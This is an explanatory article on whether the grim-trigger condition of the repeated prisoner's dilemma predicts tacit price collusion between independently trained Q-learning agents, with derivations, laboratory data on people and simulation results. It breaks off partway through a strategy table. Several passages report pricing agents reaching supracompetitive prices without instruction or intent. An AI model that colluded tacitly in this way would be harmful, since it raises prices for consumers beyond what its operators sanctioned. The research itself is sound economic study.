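# Does the grim-trigger condition of the repeated prisoner's dilemma predict tacit collusion between independently trained AI agents?

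## The prisoner's dilemma, prices and learning agents

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose between cooperating and defecting. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. If the same two players meet repeatedly, cooperating can become the better choice, because a player who defects today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Economists use this repeated game to explain tacit collusion, in which competing sellers keep their prices high without agreeing to. In the best-known version of the argument, each seller follows grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until anyone defects and then defecting forever. High prices can then last if the loss from permanently low prices outweighs the gain from undercutting once.

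Economists derived the grim-trigger condition for players who understand the game and each other's incentives. Software now sets many prices, and some of it learns to price by trial and error, with no model of the market or of its rival. The condition may not predict what these programs do.

### A market with two sellers and two prices

Two shops sell similar goods and set their prices at the same moment in each period. Each can charge a high price, near what a monopolist would choose, or a low, competitive one. Charging the high price counts as cooperating with the other shop, and charging the low price counts as defecting. A shop's profit in a period is T if it alone defects, R if both cooperate, P if both defect and S if it alone cooperates.

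| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller prices high | R = 0.8 | S = 0 |
| Seller prices low | T = 1 | P = 0.1 |

If the rival charges the high price, a seller earns 1 by undercutting and 0.8 by matching. If the rival charges the low price, a seller earns 0.1 by matching and 0 by charging the high price. The low price is better either way, so two sellers who meet only once both charge it and earn 0.1 each. This is the one-shot equilibrium, since neither seller can gain by changing only its own price. Economists call any price above the equilibrium price supracompetitive.

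The numbers are only an example. A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S, and the repeated game usually also requires 2R > T + S (here 1.6 > 1), so that the sellers cannot earn more by taking turns undercutting each other. Subtracting S from every profit and dividing by T − S puts any such game on a scale from 0 to 1 without changing any comparison. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) normalises its simulations this way. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares programs with people in a game that pays 50 for T, 25 for P and 12 for S. On the 0-to-1 scale, its P becomes 0.34 and a mutual-cooperation payoff of 40 becomes 0.74.

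How tempting it is to undercut depends on the market. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, start from two firms that make identical goods at identical cost. At a shared high price each earns half the collusive profit. A firm that shaves its price slightly takes all of it, and competition afterwards drives profit to zero, which amounts to T = 1, R = 0.5 and P = 0. An R of 0.8 suits goods that differ enough for some customers to stay with the dearer shop. (S = 0 is then the bottom of the scale and need not mean that the shop sells nothing.)

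Real sellers and most simulated ones choose among many prices. The standard simulation, from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), offers 15, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. With only two prices, an agent can't undercut slightly or set a half-collusive price. But a researcher can write down an agent's whole strategy in a line, which is why Kasberger and colleagues prefer the two-price game.

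### Repetition, patience and strategy

Repetition does not help perfectly rational sellers keep prices high if they know which period is the last. In that period neither seller can be punished later, so both price low. Because they will price low then regardless, the threat of punishment also disappears in the period before, and the same logic applies to every earlier period. The argument fails when the market has no known end.

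The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a seller in such a market puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that for a firm that can borrow and lend freely at an interest rate i, δ equals 1/(1+i). In laboratory experiments with people, δ is usually the probability that the game continues for another round.

A profit of x in every period, starting now, is worth x + δx + δ²x + …, which sums to x/(1−δ). In the example market at δ = 0.95, pricing high together forever is worth 0.8/0.05 = 16, and pricing low together forever is worth 2. The value of δ depends on the length of a period. At 5 percent interest a year, δ is about 0.95 for sellers who reprice once a year and above 0.999 for sellers who reprice every day. Calvano and colleagues use 0.95 as their baseline, and Meylahn and Schäfer go no higher than 0.85 in their main simulations,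 so interest alone would make a firm that reprices daily far more patient than the agents in either study.

Whether one undercut, worth an extra 0.2 today, puts the larger sum at risk depends on how the rival reacts. A strategy fixes a seller's action after every possible history. Histories grow without limit and a program's memory does not, so most studies let agents condition only on what both sellers did last period. That leaves four situations and two possible actions in each, hence 2⁴ = 16 strategies. Five of them come up repeatedly in the literature (C stands for cooperating, D for defecting, and the agent's own action comes first in each pair):

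| Last period | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Win-shift, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | D | C | C | C | D |
| C, D | D | D | D | D | D |
| D, C | D | D | C | D | D |
| D, D | D | D | D | C | C |

If two sellers who both play win-stay, lose-shift are pricing high and one undercuts, both price low in the next period and return to the high price in the one after. Two grim-trigger sellers would stay at the low price for good. Two sellers who play win-shift, lose-shift alternate between high and low together. Two grim-trigger sellers are in equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing its strategy alone, when δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P), which is the grim-trigger condition. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) uses the same threshold for a learning agent that faces a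 grim-trigger opponent.

### Tacit and explicit collusion

Explicit collusion requires an agreement. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes a 2016 case in which two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Their conduct was plainly illegal.

Tacit collusion requires no agreement or communication. Each seller keeps its price up because it expects retaliation if it does not. The resulting prices may look like a cartel's, but the law treats the two very differently. A finding of illegal agreement traditionally requires some proof of direct or indirect contact between the firms, and tacit collusion normally falls outside antitrust law (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2017, summarising an OECD note). In the UK, the main prohibition applies only so far as conduct amounts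 to an agreement or a "concerted practice", although the Competition and Markets Authority can also use market investigations to deal with coordination without proving that the firms reached an understanding. Programs that are instructed to maximise profit and arrive at high prices without exchanging messages are hard to fit into these rules, because this can happen without anyone at either firm intending it.

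### Q-learning

Most simulations of such programs use Q-learning, a method that Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single decision-maker in an unchanging environment. It is simple, and a few parameters describe it completely. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. In the two-price market with one period of memory, the table has four rows and two columns, so it holds eight numbers. With 15 prices, it holds 3,375. Each number, Q(s, a), estimates the discounted profit from taking action a in situation s and choosing the best-rated actions from then on.

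After each period the agent revises one number, the one for the situation it was in and the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the agent has just earned, s′ is the situation it is now in, and the last term uses the larger of the two entries in the row for s′. The learning rate, α, sets how much of the old estimate the new experience replaces.

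Suppose both sellers priced high last period, and an agent with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95 values undercutting in that situation at 10.00 and staying high at 9.95. It undercuts, the rival stays high, and the agent earns T = 1. The situation is now "I defected, the rival cooperated", where the agent's higher entry is 9. Its new estimate for undercutting after both priced high is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (1 + 0.95 × 9) = 8.5 + 1.4325, or about 9.93. This is below 9.95, so the next time both sellers have priced high, the agent will prefer to stay high. The other seven entries are unchanged. Meylahn and Schäfer multiply π by 1 − δ, which shrinks every entry by the same factor and does not change the agent's choices.

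The update contains no information about the rival's intentions. If the rival responds to an undercut with low prices, the agent earns poor profits in the situations that follow, and the entries in those rows fall. This lowers the entry for undercutting only when the agent next undercuts from high prices. The table can therefore reflect a threat only after the rival has carried it out, probably many times. The number of times depends on the learning rate α. After 20 updates, an initial estimate keeps about 4 percent of its weight at α = 0.15 and 36 percent at α = 0.05.

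An agent that always took the action it rated higher might never learn that the other one earns more. The agent therefore picks an action at random with probability ε, the exploration rate, and otherwise takes the one it rates higher. A random pick between two prices lands on the preferred one half the time, so at ε = 0.1 the agent departs from its preferred price in 5 percent of periods.

Some researchers keep the exploration rate ε constant and others let it decay, commonly as ε = e^(−βt) after t periods. At β = 0.000004, the value Calvano and colleagues focus on, ε is still 67 percent after 100,000 periods, falls below 2 percent after a million and is about 0.03 percent after two million. Cooperation rates from the two designs are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Under decay, agents usually settle, and Calvano and colleagues end a run once neither agent's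 preferred action has changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. Kasberger and colleagues wait for 100 million such periods, then switch off learning and exploration and record 1,000 periods of play between the two frozen policies. Under constant exploration, the agents keep disturbing each other and switching strategies. Meylahn and Schäfer choose this design because a program in a changing market has reason to keep experimenting, and they measure the share of time the agents spend in cooperative strategies.

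### Two senses of "independently trained"

In most studies, two agents with separate tables learn by playing against each other. Computer scientists call this independent learning because each agent treats the other as part of its environment. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) describes the commercial equivalent, in which two rival firms each hand pricing to an agent, nobody tells either agent to collude, and the agents exchange no messages unless the marketplace provides a channel. The agents are independent in that they share no table and no goal, but they form a co-trained pair because each did all its training against one rival that was adapting to it. Q-learning's mathematical guarantee of finding the best policy does not hold when an agent's environment includes another learner.

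"Independently trained" can also mean that the agents learned in separate runs, each with its own partner, and meet only afterwards. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) separated the training context from the testing context. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) borrow two terms from experimental economics, calling a test of a pair that learned together a partner design and a test that matches frozen policies from different runs a stranger test. An agent that has learned a rule for punishing undercutters should still apply it against a new opponent, but a routine that two agents developed together may not carry over.

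The same terms also describe how agents are matched while they are still learning, which is easy to confuse with the stranger test. In what Kasberger and colleagues call stranger matching, agents change partners within a group between repeated games and continue to learn. Arslan and colleagues randomly assign agents to permanent or rotating partners. An agent with rotating partners has met several rivals, but it has trained with all of them.

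Which sense fits a real market depends on how firms deploy the software. If two retailers' pricing programs have repriced against each other for a year, they resemble a co-trained pair. If the retailers instead bought from different vendors that each trained its product offline, the programs resemble agents from separate runs, at least until they have had time to learn from live sales. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso regard the offline case as the one that matters for deployment, but most of the evidence concerns co-trained pairs.

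### What the condition might predict

Meeting the grim-trigger condition makes mutual high pricing a possible equilibrium, but always defecting remains an equilibrium at every discount factor. The condition's derivation therefore doesn't support using it to predict where cooperation occurs, even for ideal players. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory can identify the equilibria open to an industry but not which one it will reach. A researcher can still test the condition as a literal prediction by counting how often agents cooperate under combinations of payoffs and discount factors that meet it and under those that don't.

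A weaker claim is that cooperation should become more common when joint high prices are more profitable and when δ is larger. This follows because the threshold (T−R)/(T−P) falls as R rises, and a more patient agent clears it more easily. Agents could fit this pattern and still start cooperating at the wrong δ, for example at 0.6 in a game whose threshold is 0.3.

In the derivation, sellers keep prices high because a threat deters undercutting. Calvano and colleagues, following the economist Joseph Harrington, use the word collusion only for high prices that rest on such a scheme of reward and punishment, since agents might also price high because they have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. For Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, a punishment scheme must respond to departures from a prescribed path, and the response must make departing unprofitable. The threat must also be credible,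 meaning that carrying it out is in the punisher's own interest. Counting high prices cannot establish any of this, so a researcher has to force one agent to undercut, watch how the rival responds, and work out whether some other undercut would have been profitable. The result matters for how long high prices would last in practice. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to discard programs that grossly fail to optimise, but a firm would have no such reason to discard a program whose high price is the best reply to its rival.

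## The grim-trigger condition

Suppose both shops in the example market play grim trigger and have charged the high price so far, and one of them considers undercutting. If it stays at the high price, it earns R in this period and every later one, which is worth R/(1−δ). If it undercuts, it earns T now. The rival then prices low forever, and the best reply is to price low too, for P a period. Those profits start one period late, so they are worth δP/(1−δ). Staying is at least as good when

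R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP. Collecting the terms in δ gives δ(T−P) ≥ T−R, or

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

In the example, the threshold is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. At δ = 0.2, undercutting is worth 1.025 and keeping the price high is worth 1, so a seller this impatient undercuts. At δ = 0.25, keeping the price high is worth more, 1.07 against 1.03, and at δ = 0.95 it is worth 16 against 2.9. Waiting before undercutting doesn't help, because the seller faces the same comparison in every period as long as both prices have stayed high.

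A low P lowers the threshold, just as a high R does. If P were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the threshold would rise from 0.22 to 0.4. Fierce competition after a breakdown makes high prices easier to sustain because sellers have more to lose.

The calculation assumes that each seller chooses between two prices and always sees what its rival did last period. With many prices, each price the sellers might sustain has its own T and R, and so its own threshold.

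### Why the punishment is credible

A seller's threat to punish is credible even though punishing cuts its own earnings from 0.8 to 0.1 a period. Under grim trigger, both sellers price low after any undercut, including their own. A seller that expects its rival to price low forever, whatever it does, earns P by also pricing low and only S by charging the high price, so pricing low is its best reply.

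A pair of strategies is subgame-perfect if neither player could gain by changing its own strategy after any history, even one the strategies would never produce. Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, checks grim trigger against this standard using the one-step deviation principle, under which it is enough to rule out gains from departing once and then returning to the strategy. If nobody has defected, the comparison is the one above, and cooperating is best when the grim-trigger condition holds. Once either player has defected, defecting is best at any δ.

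Subgame perfection requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone. Two sellers stuck at the low price would both earn more if they agreed to forget the undercut and start again, and a seller that expected this would have less reason not to undercut. Theorists call this renegotiation. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013), summarizing their results, reports that it shrinks the range of equilibrium outcomes only slightly.

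### Why no harsher threat lowers the threshold

In a prisoner's dilemma, no other punishment can sustain high prices between less patient sellers. The payoff S is lower than P, but a seller receives S only if it charges the high price while its rival charges the low one. By always pricing low, it can guarantee itself at least P in every period, whatever the rival does. Economists call P the minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which an opponent can hold a player who replies as well as possible.

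A seller that undercuts can therefore guarantee itself at least T + δP/(1−δ), whatever strategy its rival follows. If this exceeds R/(1−δ), undercutting is profitable, and no pair of strategies can keep both prices high forever in equilibrium. Grim trigger holds the undercutter to its minimax payoff in every later period, so it can sustain high prices whenever any strategy can. Milder punishments work only if sellers are more patient. Win-stay, lose-shift, which punishes for a single period, has a threshold of about 0.29 in the example.

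*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) includes an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which the set of equilibria changes abruptly at δ = 1/2. Below that threshold, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every period, but at exactly 1/2 there are many more, including grim trigger.

The condition is exact only for permanent mutual cooperation. Sellers could also take turns pricing high while the other prices low, and enforce this by pricing low forever if anyone deviates. A seller is most tempted to deviate when it is its turn to charge the high price and earn S. It could price low and earn P instead, but it would then earn P in every later period. Complying is at least as profitable if S + δT ≥ P + δP, which gives δ ≥ (P−S)/(T−P), or 0.11 in the example. So at δ = 0.15 the two shops cannot both keep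 their prices high, but they can alternate and earn about 0.5 a period on average, five times the competitive profit. People find alternating hard. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments, describes one in which Dal Bó compared two payoff tables at δ = 0.5, one that allowed mutual cooperation in equilibrium and one that allowed only alternation. Mutual cooperation was more common under the first table, and there was some evidence of alternation under the second.

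### Slack

Knowing that a game meets the condition does not tell a researcher by how much. Schaefer measures this on a rescaled game, subtracting P from every payoff and dividing by T − P. (The 0-to-1 scale of the previous section started from S instead.) T becomes 1, P becomes 0 and mutual cooperation pays

r = (R−P)/(T−P).

The old threshold, (T−R)/(T−P), equals 1 − r, so the grim-trigger condition becomes r + δ ≥ 1. On a chart with r on one axis and δ on the other, the games that just meet it lie on a straight line, and the shortest distance from any game to that line is

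slack = (δ + r − 1)/√2.

Slack is zero on the line and negative where the condition fails. Its maximum is 1/√2, or about 0.71, reached when δ and r both equal 1. In the example market, r = 0.78, so slack is 0.20 at δ = 0.5 and 0.51 at δ = 0.95, which is 73 percent of the maximum. Slack does not depend on S, the payoff from cooperating alone.

### More than two sellers

The two-firm market of Ivaldi and colleagues, with identical goods and identical costs, extends to n sellers. If M is the monopoly profit, each seller earns M/n at the monopoly price. An undercutter earns almost M for one period and nothing afterwards. High prices last if

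(M/n)/(1−δ) ≥ M, which gives δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. It rises because each additional seller reduces everyone's share of the collusive profit but leaves the profit from undercutting unchanged. Sellers with δ = 0.95 could in principle sustain the monopoly price in a market of 20, though few economists would expect them to do so without talking to each other.

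### The folk theorem

Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma is one case of a much more general result, called the folk theorem because game theorists knew a version of it before anyone published a proof. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that in any repeated game, players who are patient enough can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than a one-shot equilibrium does. They sustain it by switching to that equilibrium forever once anyone deviates. These strategies are also subgame-perfect, because no player can gain by deviating alone while the others play the one-shot equilibrium forever.

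Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to payoffs below the one-shot equilibrium, as long as each player still gets more than the minimax payoff. In their proof for two players, each player responds to a deviation by holding the other down to the minimax payoff for a fixed number of periods, and then both return to the original path. If anyone deviates during this punishment, it starts again, which gives players a reason to carry it out even though it hurts them too. With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition, which ensures that the players can reward those who carry out a punishment.

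The extension adds nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because the one-shot equilibrium already gives each player the minimax payoff. It matters in some markets, where a firm can hurt its rival more than ordinary competition would, for instance by pricing below the competitive level.

For two patient sellers in the example market, the theorem allows any feasible pair of average profits above 0.1 each. They might both earn 0.8, alternate and earn 0.5, or settle on an arrangement in which one earns far more than the other. They might also earn 0.1 each forever, since always defecting remains an equilibrium however patient they are. The economist Jean Tirole called this multiplicity "an embarrassment of riches", as Dal Bó and Fréchette recall. A common response, which Tirole also described, is to assume that firms will coordinate on an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for all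 of them, but the theorem doesn't support that assumption.

### Risk dominance

In the derivation of the grim-trigger condition, each seller is certain that its rival plays grim trigger. A real seller might worry that the rival will price low from the start. With only these two strategies in play, the example market at δ = 0.25 gives a seller the following totals:

| | Rival plays grim trigger | Rival always defects |
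|---|---|---|
| Seller plays grim trigger | R/(1−δ) = 1.07 | S + δP/(1−δ) = 0.03 |
| Seller always defects | T + δP/(1−δ) = 1.03 | P/(1−δ) = 0.13 |

The grim-trigger condition holds at this δ, but the possible loss from playing grim trigger is larger than the possible gain. By cooperating, the seller gains about 0.03 if the rival also plays grim trigger, but loses 0.10 in the first period if the rival always defects. A seller that thought both strategies equally likely would therefore defect.

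Grim trigger is risk-dominant when it is the better choice against such an opponent, equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. The gain in the first column must then be at least as large as the loss in the second:

R/(1−δ) − T − δP/(1−δ) ≥ P − S.

Multiplying by 1−δ and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (T+P−R−S)/(T−S),

which is 0.30 in the example. The numerator is that of the grim-trigger threshold plus P − S, and so is the denominator. Adding the same positive amount to both parts of a fraction below 1 always raises it, so the risk-dominance threshold is always the stricter of the two.

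The risk-dominance threshold also depends on S, the profit from cooperating alone, as *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) emphasises. If S were −0.5 instead of zero, the risk-dominance threshold would rise from 0.30 to 0.53, while the grim-trigger threshold would stay at 0.22. A seller that is sure its rival will cooperate can ignore S, since it never expects to receive it.

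A probability of one half is only a convention. A more informative question is how confident a seller must be that its rival plays grim trigger before it should do the same. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) calls the range of beliefs at which defecting pays more the basin of attraction of always defect. Its size is the critical probability

p* = (P−S)/(P−S+G), where G = R/(1−δ) − T − δP/(1−δ).

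G is the gain from cooperating with a grim-trigger player. In the example, the required confidence falls quickly as the sellers become more patient:

| Discount factor δ | Confidence needed to play grim trigger |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | none is enough |
| 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.30 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 0.8% |

At the grim-trigger threshold, a seller would need to be completely certain that the other will cooperate. Andres separates tacit from explicit collusion by how confident the players are. Players who can't communicate are as uncertain as possible, so the risk-dominance threshold applies to them. If they can agree beforehand to cooperate, their confidence rises, perhaps to 90 percent, and the threshold falls towards the grim-trigger one. In the example market, it would fall to 0.23. People in Andres's experiments did cooperate more when they could communicate, but changing S still affected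 how often they cooperated, so an agreement had not removed all their doubt.

### Cooperation between people in the laboratory

Experimenters test these thresholds by paying people to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) sought to replace the usual grim-trigger threshold with a better predictor. They started from properties that a sensible rule should have. Breitmoser lists these as requirements that rescaling all the payoffs should make no difference, more patience should favour cooperation, and cooperation should disappear as S becomes extremely bad. The temptation to defect, T − R, and the loss from cooperating alone, P − S, should also carry equal weight. These requirements lead to the risk-dominance threshold. In *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, Blonski and Spagnolo (2015) later derived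 the same threshold by measuring how risky a cooperative equilibrium is compared with always defecting.

Blonski and colleagues then tested versions of the game in which the two thresholds gave different predictions, and people's cooperation followed the stricter one. Breitmoser reanalysed their data together with data from three other experiments, covering about 37,000 decisions by 748 people in all. First-round cooperation reached 50 percent almost exactly where δ crossed the risk-dominance threshold.

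Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey pools 15 papers, with 2,415 people and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. People in these experiments played many repeated games, mostly against a new partner each time, so they could learn. The percentage who cooperated in the first round of a game was as follows:

| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim-trigger condition fails | 34 | 14 | 17 |
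| Grim-trigger condition holds | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| Grim trigger is not risk-dominant | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Grim trigger is risk-dominant | 54 | 56 | 63 |

The condition is much better at ruling out cooperation than at predicting it. When it isn't met, experienced players seldom cooperate. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, an earlier experiment by the same two economists, concluded that cooperation must be a possible equilibrium to arise with experience. But when the condition is met, only about half of the players cooperate on average, and the rate varies widely between games. In one treatment by Blonski and colleagues, δ was 0.75 and the grim-trigger threshold only 0.5, but cooperating with someone who defected was so costly that the risk-dominance threshold was 0.9, and cooperation was very low. More generally, the survey finds that when the grim-trigger condition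 holds but grim trigger is not risk-dominant, people cooperate about as rarely as in a one-shot game.

Risk dominance doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Two treatments with δ = 0.875 met the stricter threshold, yet 86 percent of people cooperated at the start of the seventh game in one and at most 35 percent in the other. The cost of cooperating alone, P − S, was a third of the gain from mutual cooperation, R − P, in the first treatment and three and a half times that gain in the second.

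The size of the margin therefore matters. Dal Bó and Fréchette compare three measures of it: the distance between δ and the grim-trigger threshold (Schaefer's slack multiplied by √2), the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold, and the size of the basin of attraction of always defect. By the fifteenth game, cooperation rises by roughly 10 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in the first measure, but only where the grim-trigger condition holds. Dal Bó and Fréchette judge this measure inferior to the other two because it leaves out S, which clearly affects what people do. They can't say which of the others predicts better, since the two are very highly correlated across the available experiments, but they prefer the basin on theoretical grounds. Cooperation is high only when the basin is small.

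The effect of δ grows considerably with experience. In a 1978 experiment by Roth and Murnighan, people played only one repeated game at each δ, and first-round cooperation rose from 19 percent at δ = 0.105 to 36 percent at δ = 0.895. From newer data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that by a fifteenth game with the same payoffs, the same increase in δ would raise cooperation from 20 to 81 percent. People also learn from the partners they meet. A player whose previous partner opened by cooperating is 12 percentage points more likely to open the next game by cooperating, which is consistent with people revising their estimate of how many others cooperate. If a group's initial beliefs are close to the edge of the basin of attraction, a few early games could determine whether the group ends up cooperating.

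People mostly use strategies that punish defection. Always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat account for the majority of play in 15 of the 17 treatments for which the survey reports estimates. Unconditional cooperation is rare, and win-stay, lose-shift is never common. When Dal Bó and Fréchette asked people to choose complete strategies for a game with a small temptation at δ = 0.75, 35 percent chose grim trigger and 30 percent tit-for-tat. Breitmoser argues instead that players cooperate after mutual cooperation and defect after mutual defection, as grim trigger requires, but choose at random when only one of them defected. If so, an undercut would sometimes go unpunished. In reply to a later version of this argument, Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that five simple strategies without randomness exactly fit 84 percent of experienced play in games that lasted more than one round.

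People depart from the theory even when they know the other player's strategy. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), participants knew they were playing against a computer programmed with grim trigger. The payoffs put the threshold at δ = 0.5, so to earn the most, a player should have always cooperated when δ was higher and always defected when it was lower. Among students in the main experiment, first-round cooperation rose from 10 percent at δ = 0.1 to 76 percent at δ = 0.7, a steeper response than in games between people. Yet across three groups of participants, only 1 to 3 percent followed the optimal rule in every round. Between 40 and 54 percent cooperated at least once after setting off the computer's permanent defection, which could only cost them money. Others began by cooperating and then defected in a round they guessed would be the last, although every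 round was equally likely to end the game.

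## Cooperation rates of learning agents on both sides of the condition

Kasberger and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that people have also played in laboratories. In every game, T is 50, P is 25 and S is 12, while R is 32, 40 or 48 and δ is 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. The grim-trigger condition fails only in the game with R = 32 and δ = 0.5.

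The researchers trained 1,000 pairs of agents on each game. In their baseline, agents remember one period, have a learning rate of 0.15 and stop exploring fairly soon, with the exploration rate falling below 1 percent after about 9,000 periods. Random exploration alone leads an agent to try each action in each situation about 20 times. The table shows the percentage of choices in which the frozen policies cooperated and the same percentage for people. "Confidence needed" is p*, the lowest probability of its rival playing grim trigger at which a player should play it too.

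| R | δ | Grim-trigger threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Confidence needed | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.82 | none is enough | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 81% | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 22% | 9.0 | 36.4 |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% | 37.8 | 51.6 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 72% | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 27% | 0.4 | 59.6 |
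| 40 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 9% | 39.1 | 79.7 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 5% | 55.4 | 82.5 |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 38% | 2.8 | 45.1 |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 16% | 31.1 | 68.2 |
| 48 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 6% | 66.1 | 88.9 |
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 3% | 60.0 | 87.8 |

Agents never cooperated in the game that violates the condition, but they cooperated less than 3 percent of the time in four of the eleven games that satisfy it. In one of these four, with R = 48 and δ = 0.5, δ is more than six times the threshold. Risk dominance is a somewhat better predictor, but it also overpredicts cooperation. Of the nine games that meet its stricter threshold, two have cooperation rates below 3 percent and another has a rate of 9 percent.

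These results hardly depend on the values in the agents' tables at the start of training. Kasberger and colleagues tried five other sets of starting values, from very pessimistic to very optimistic. Each time, cooperation stayed below 3 percent in the same four games and at zero in the game that violates the condition.

The researchers conclude that the condition is necessary but not sufficient for cooperation, as experimenters have found with people. They have strong evidence that it is not sufficient, but their evidence that it is necessary comes from a single game. Agents also never cooperated in two neighbouring games that satisfy the condition, so they might have failed to cooperate in that game for reasons unrelated to the condition. Other researchers have seen Q-learning agents with no memory cooperate, although such agents cannot punish defection and their only equilibrium is to defect.

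### What the size of the margin predicts

The confidence column predicts the agents' behaviour better than either threshold does. Ordered from the least confidence needed to the most, the cooperation rates are 60, 55, 66, 39, 38, 31, 9, 0.4, 2.8, 0, 0 and 0 percent. Agents cooperated at least 31 percent of the time where a player would need less than 17 percent confidence, and at most 9 percent of the time elsewhere.

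Although p* is a measure of confidence in a rival, it predicts cooperation between Q-learning agents, which hold no beliefs about their rivals. It depends only on P − S and on G, the gain from cooperating with a grim-trigger player. P − S is 13 in all of these games, so ranking them by p* is the same as ranking them by G. The results therefore show that agents cooperate more when lasting cooperation is worth more. Because S never changes, we can't tell from these games whether a low S discourages agents as it discourages people.

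*Lab to Algorithms* (Boczoń, Vespa and Wilson, 2024) focuses on this measure, the basin of attraction of always defect, and uses Q-learning agents with two internal states. Kasberger and colleagues report that these agents, too, cooperated less when the basin was larger. The agents cooperated more when they updated only the entry for the action they had taken, as the agents in the twelve games do, than when they also updated the entry for the other action.

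Slack, the amount by which δ exceeds the grim-trigger threshold, predicts cooperation less well. With R = 32 and δ = 0.95, slack is 0.23 and agents cooperate 38 percent of the time. With R = 48 and δ = 0.5, slack is almost twice as large, at 0.42, but they cooperate only 2.8 percent of the time. Slack gives equal weight to δ and to r, the rescaled payoff from mutual cooperation, but the agents respond more to δ. Across all the learning rates and exploration settings that Kasberger and colleagues tried with one-period memory, a 0.1 increase in δ is associated with an average of 8.8 percentage points more cooperation, and a 0.1 increase in r with 5.1 points more.

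### Agents compared with people

People cooperated more often than the baseline agents in all twelve games, averaging 54 percent of the time compared with 25 percent for the agents. The difference is statistically significant in eight games. The largest gap is at R = 40 and δ = 0.75, where people cooperated 60 percent of the time and agents almost never did.

The two sets of rates still rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.87 across the twelve games. In a separate comparison, Schaefer found correlations consistently above 0.8. A regulator could therefore use what economists know about people to judge which markets make collusion easier for Q-learning agents, but not how much collusion to expect. Even the comparison between markets may not hold for other kinds of program, since an early language model that Kasberger and colleagues tested did not respond to R or δ.

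Kasberger and colleagues suggest that people do better than learning agents in difficult games because people can guess at each other's intentions and have cooperated with others all their lives. An agent starts with no experience, and its rival at first acts mostly at random. Defecting always earns a higher payoff against a rival whose choices do not depend on the agent's own, so early training pushes both agents towards defection, and any cooperation has to develop after that.

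The two sets of rates are not directly comparable, because the agents had finished learning, whereas the rates for people include their first attempts. Kasberger and colleagues ran their own experiments with 240 people on four of the twelve games, those in which δ is at least 0.9 and R at least 40. By the last repeated game of a session, these participants cooperated between 86 and 99 percent of the time, so comparing the agents with experienced people would widen the gap. People also changed partners between repeated games, while each agent kept the same one.

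### The strategies behind the rates

For agents with one-period memory, the researchers read the strategies directly from the Q-tables. The next table shows the percentage of agents that learned each strategy in the six games with the most cooperation.

| R | δ | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Win-shift, lose-shift | Grim trigger | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
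| 32 | 0.95 | 34 | 9 | 17 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 43 | 6 | 7 | 18 | 7 | 0 | 18 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 23 | 13 | 19 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
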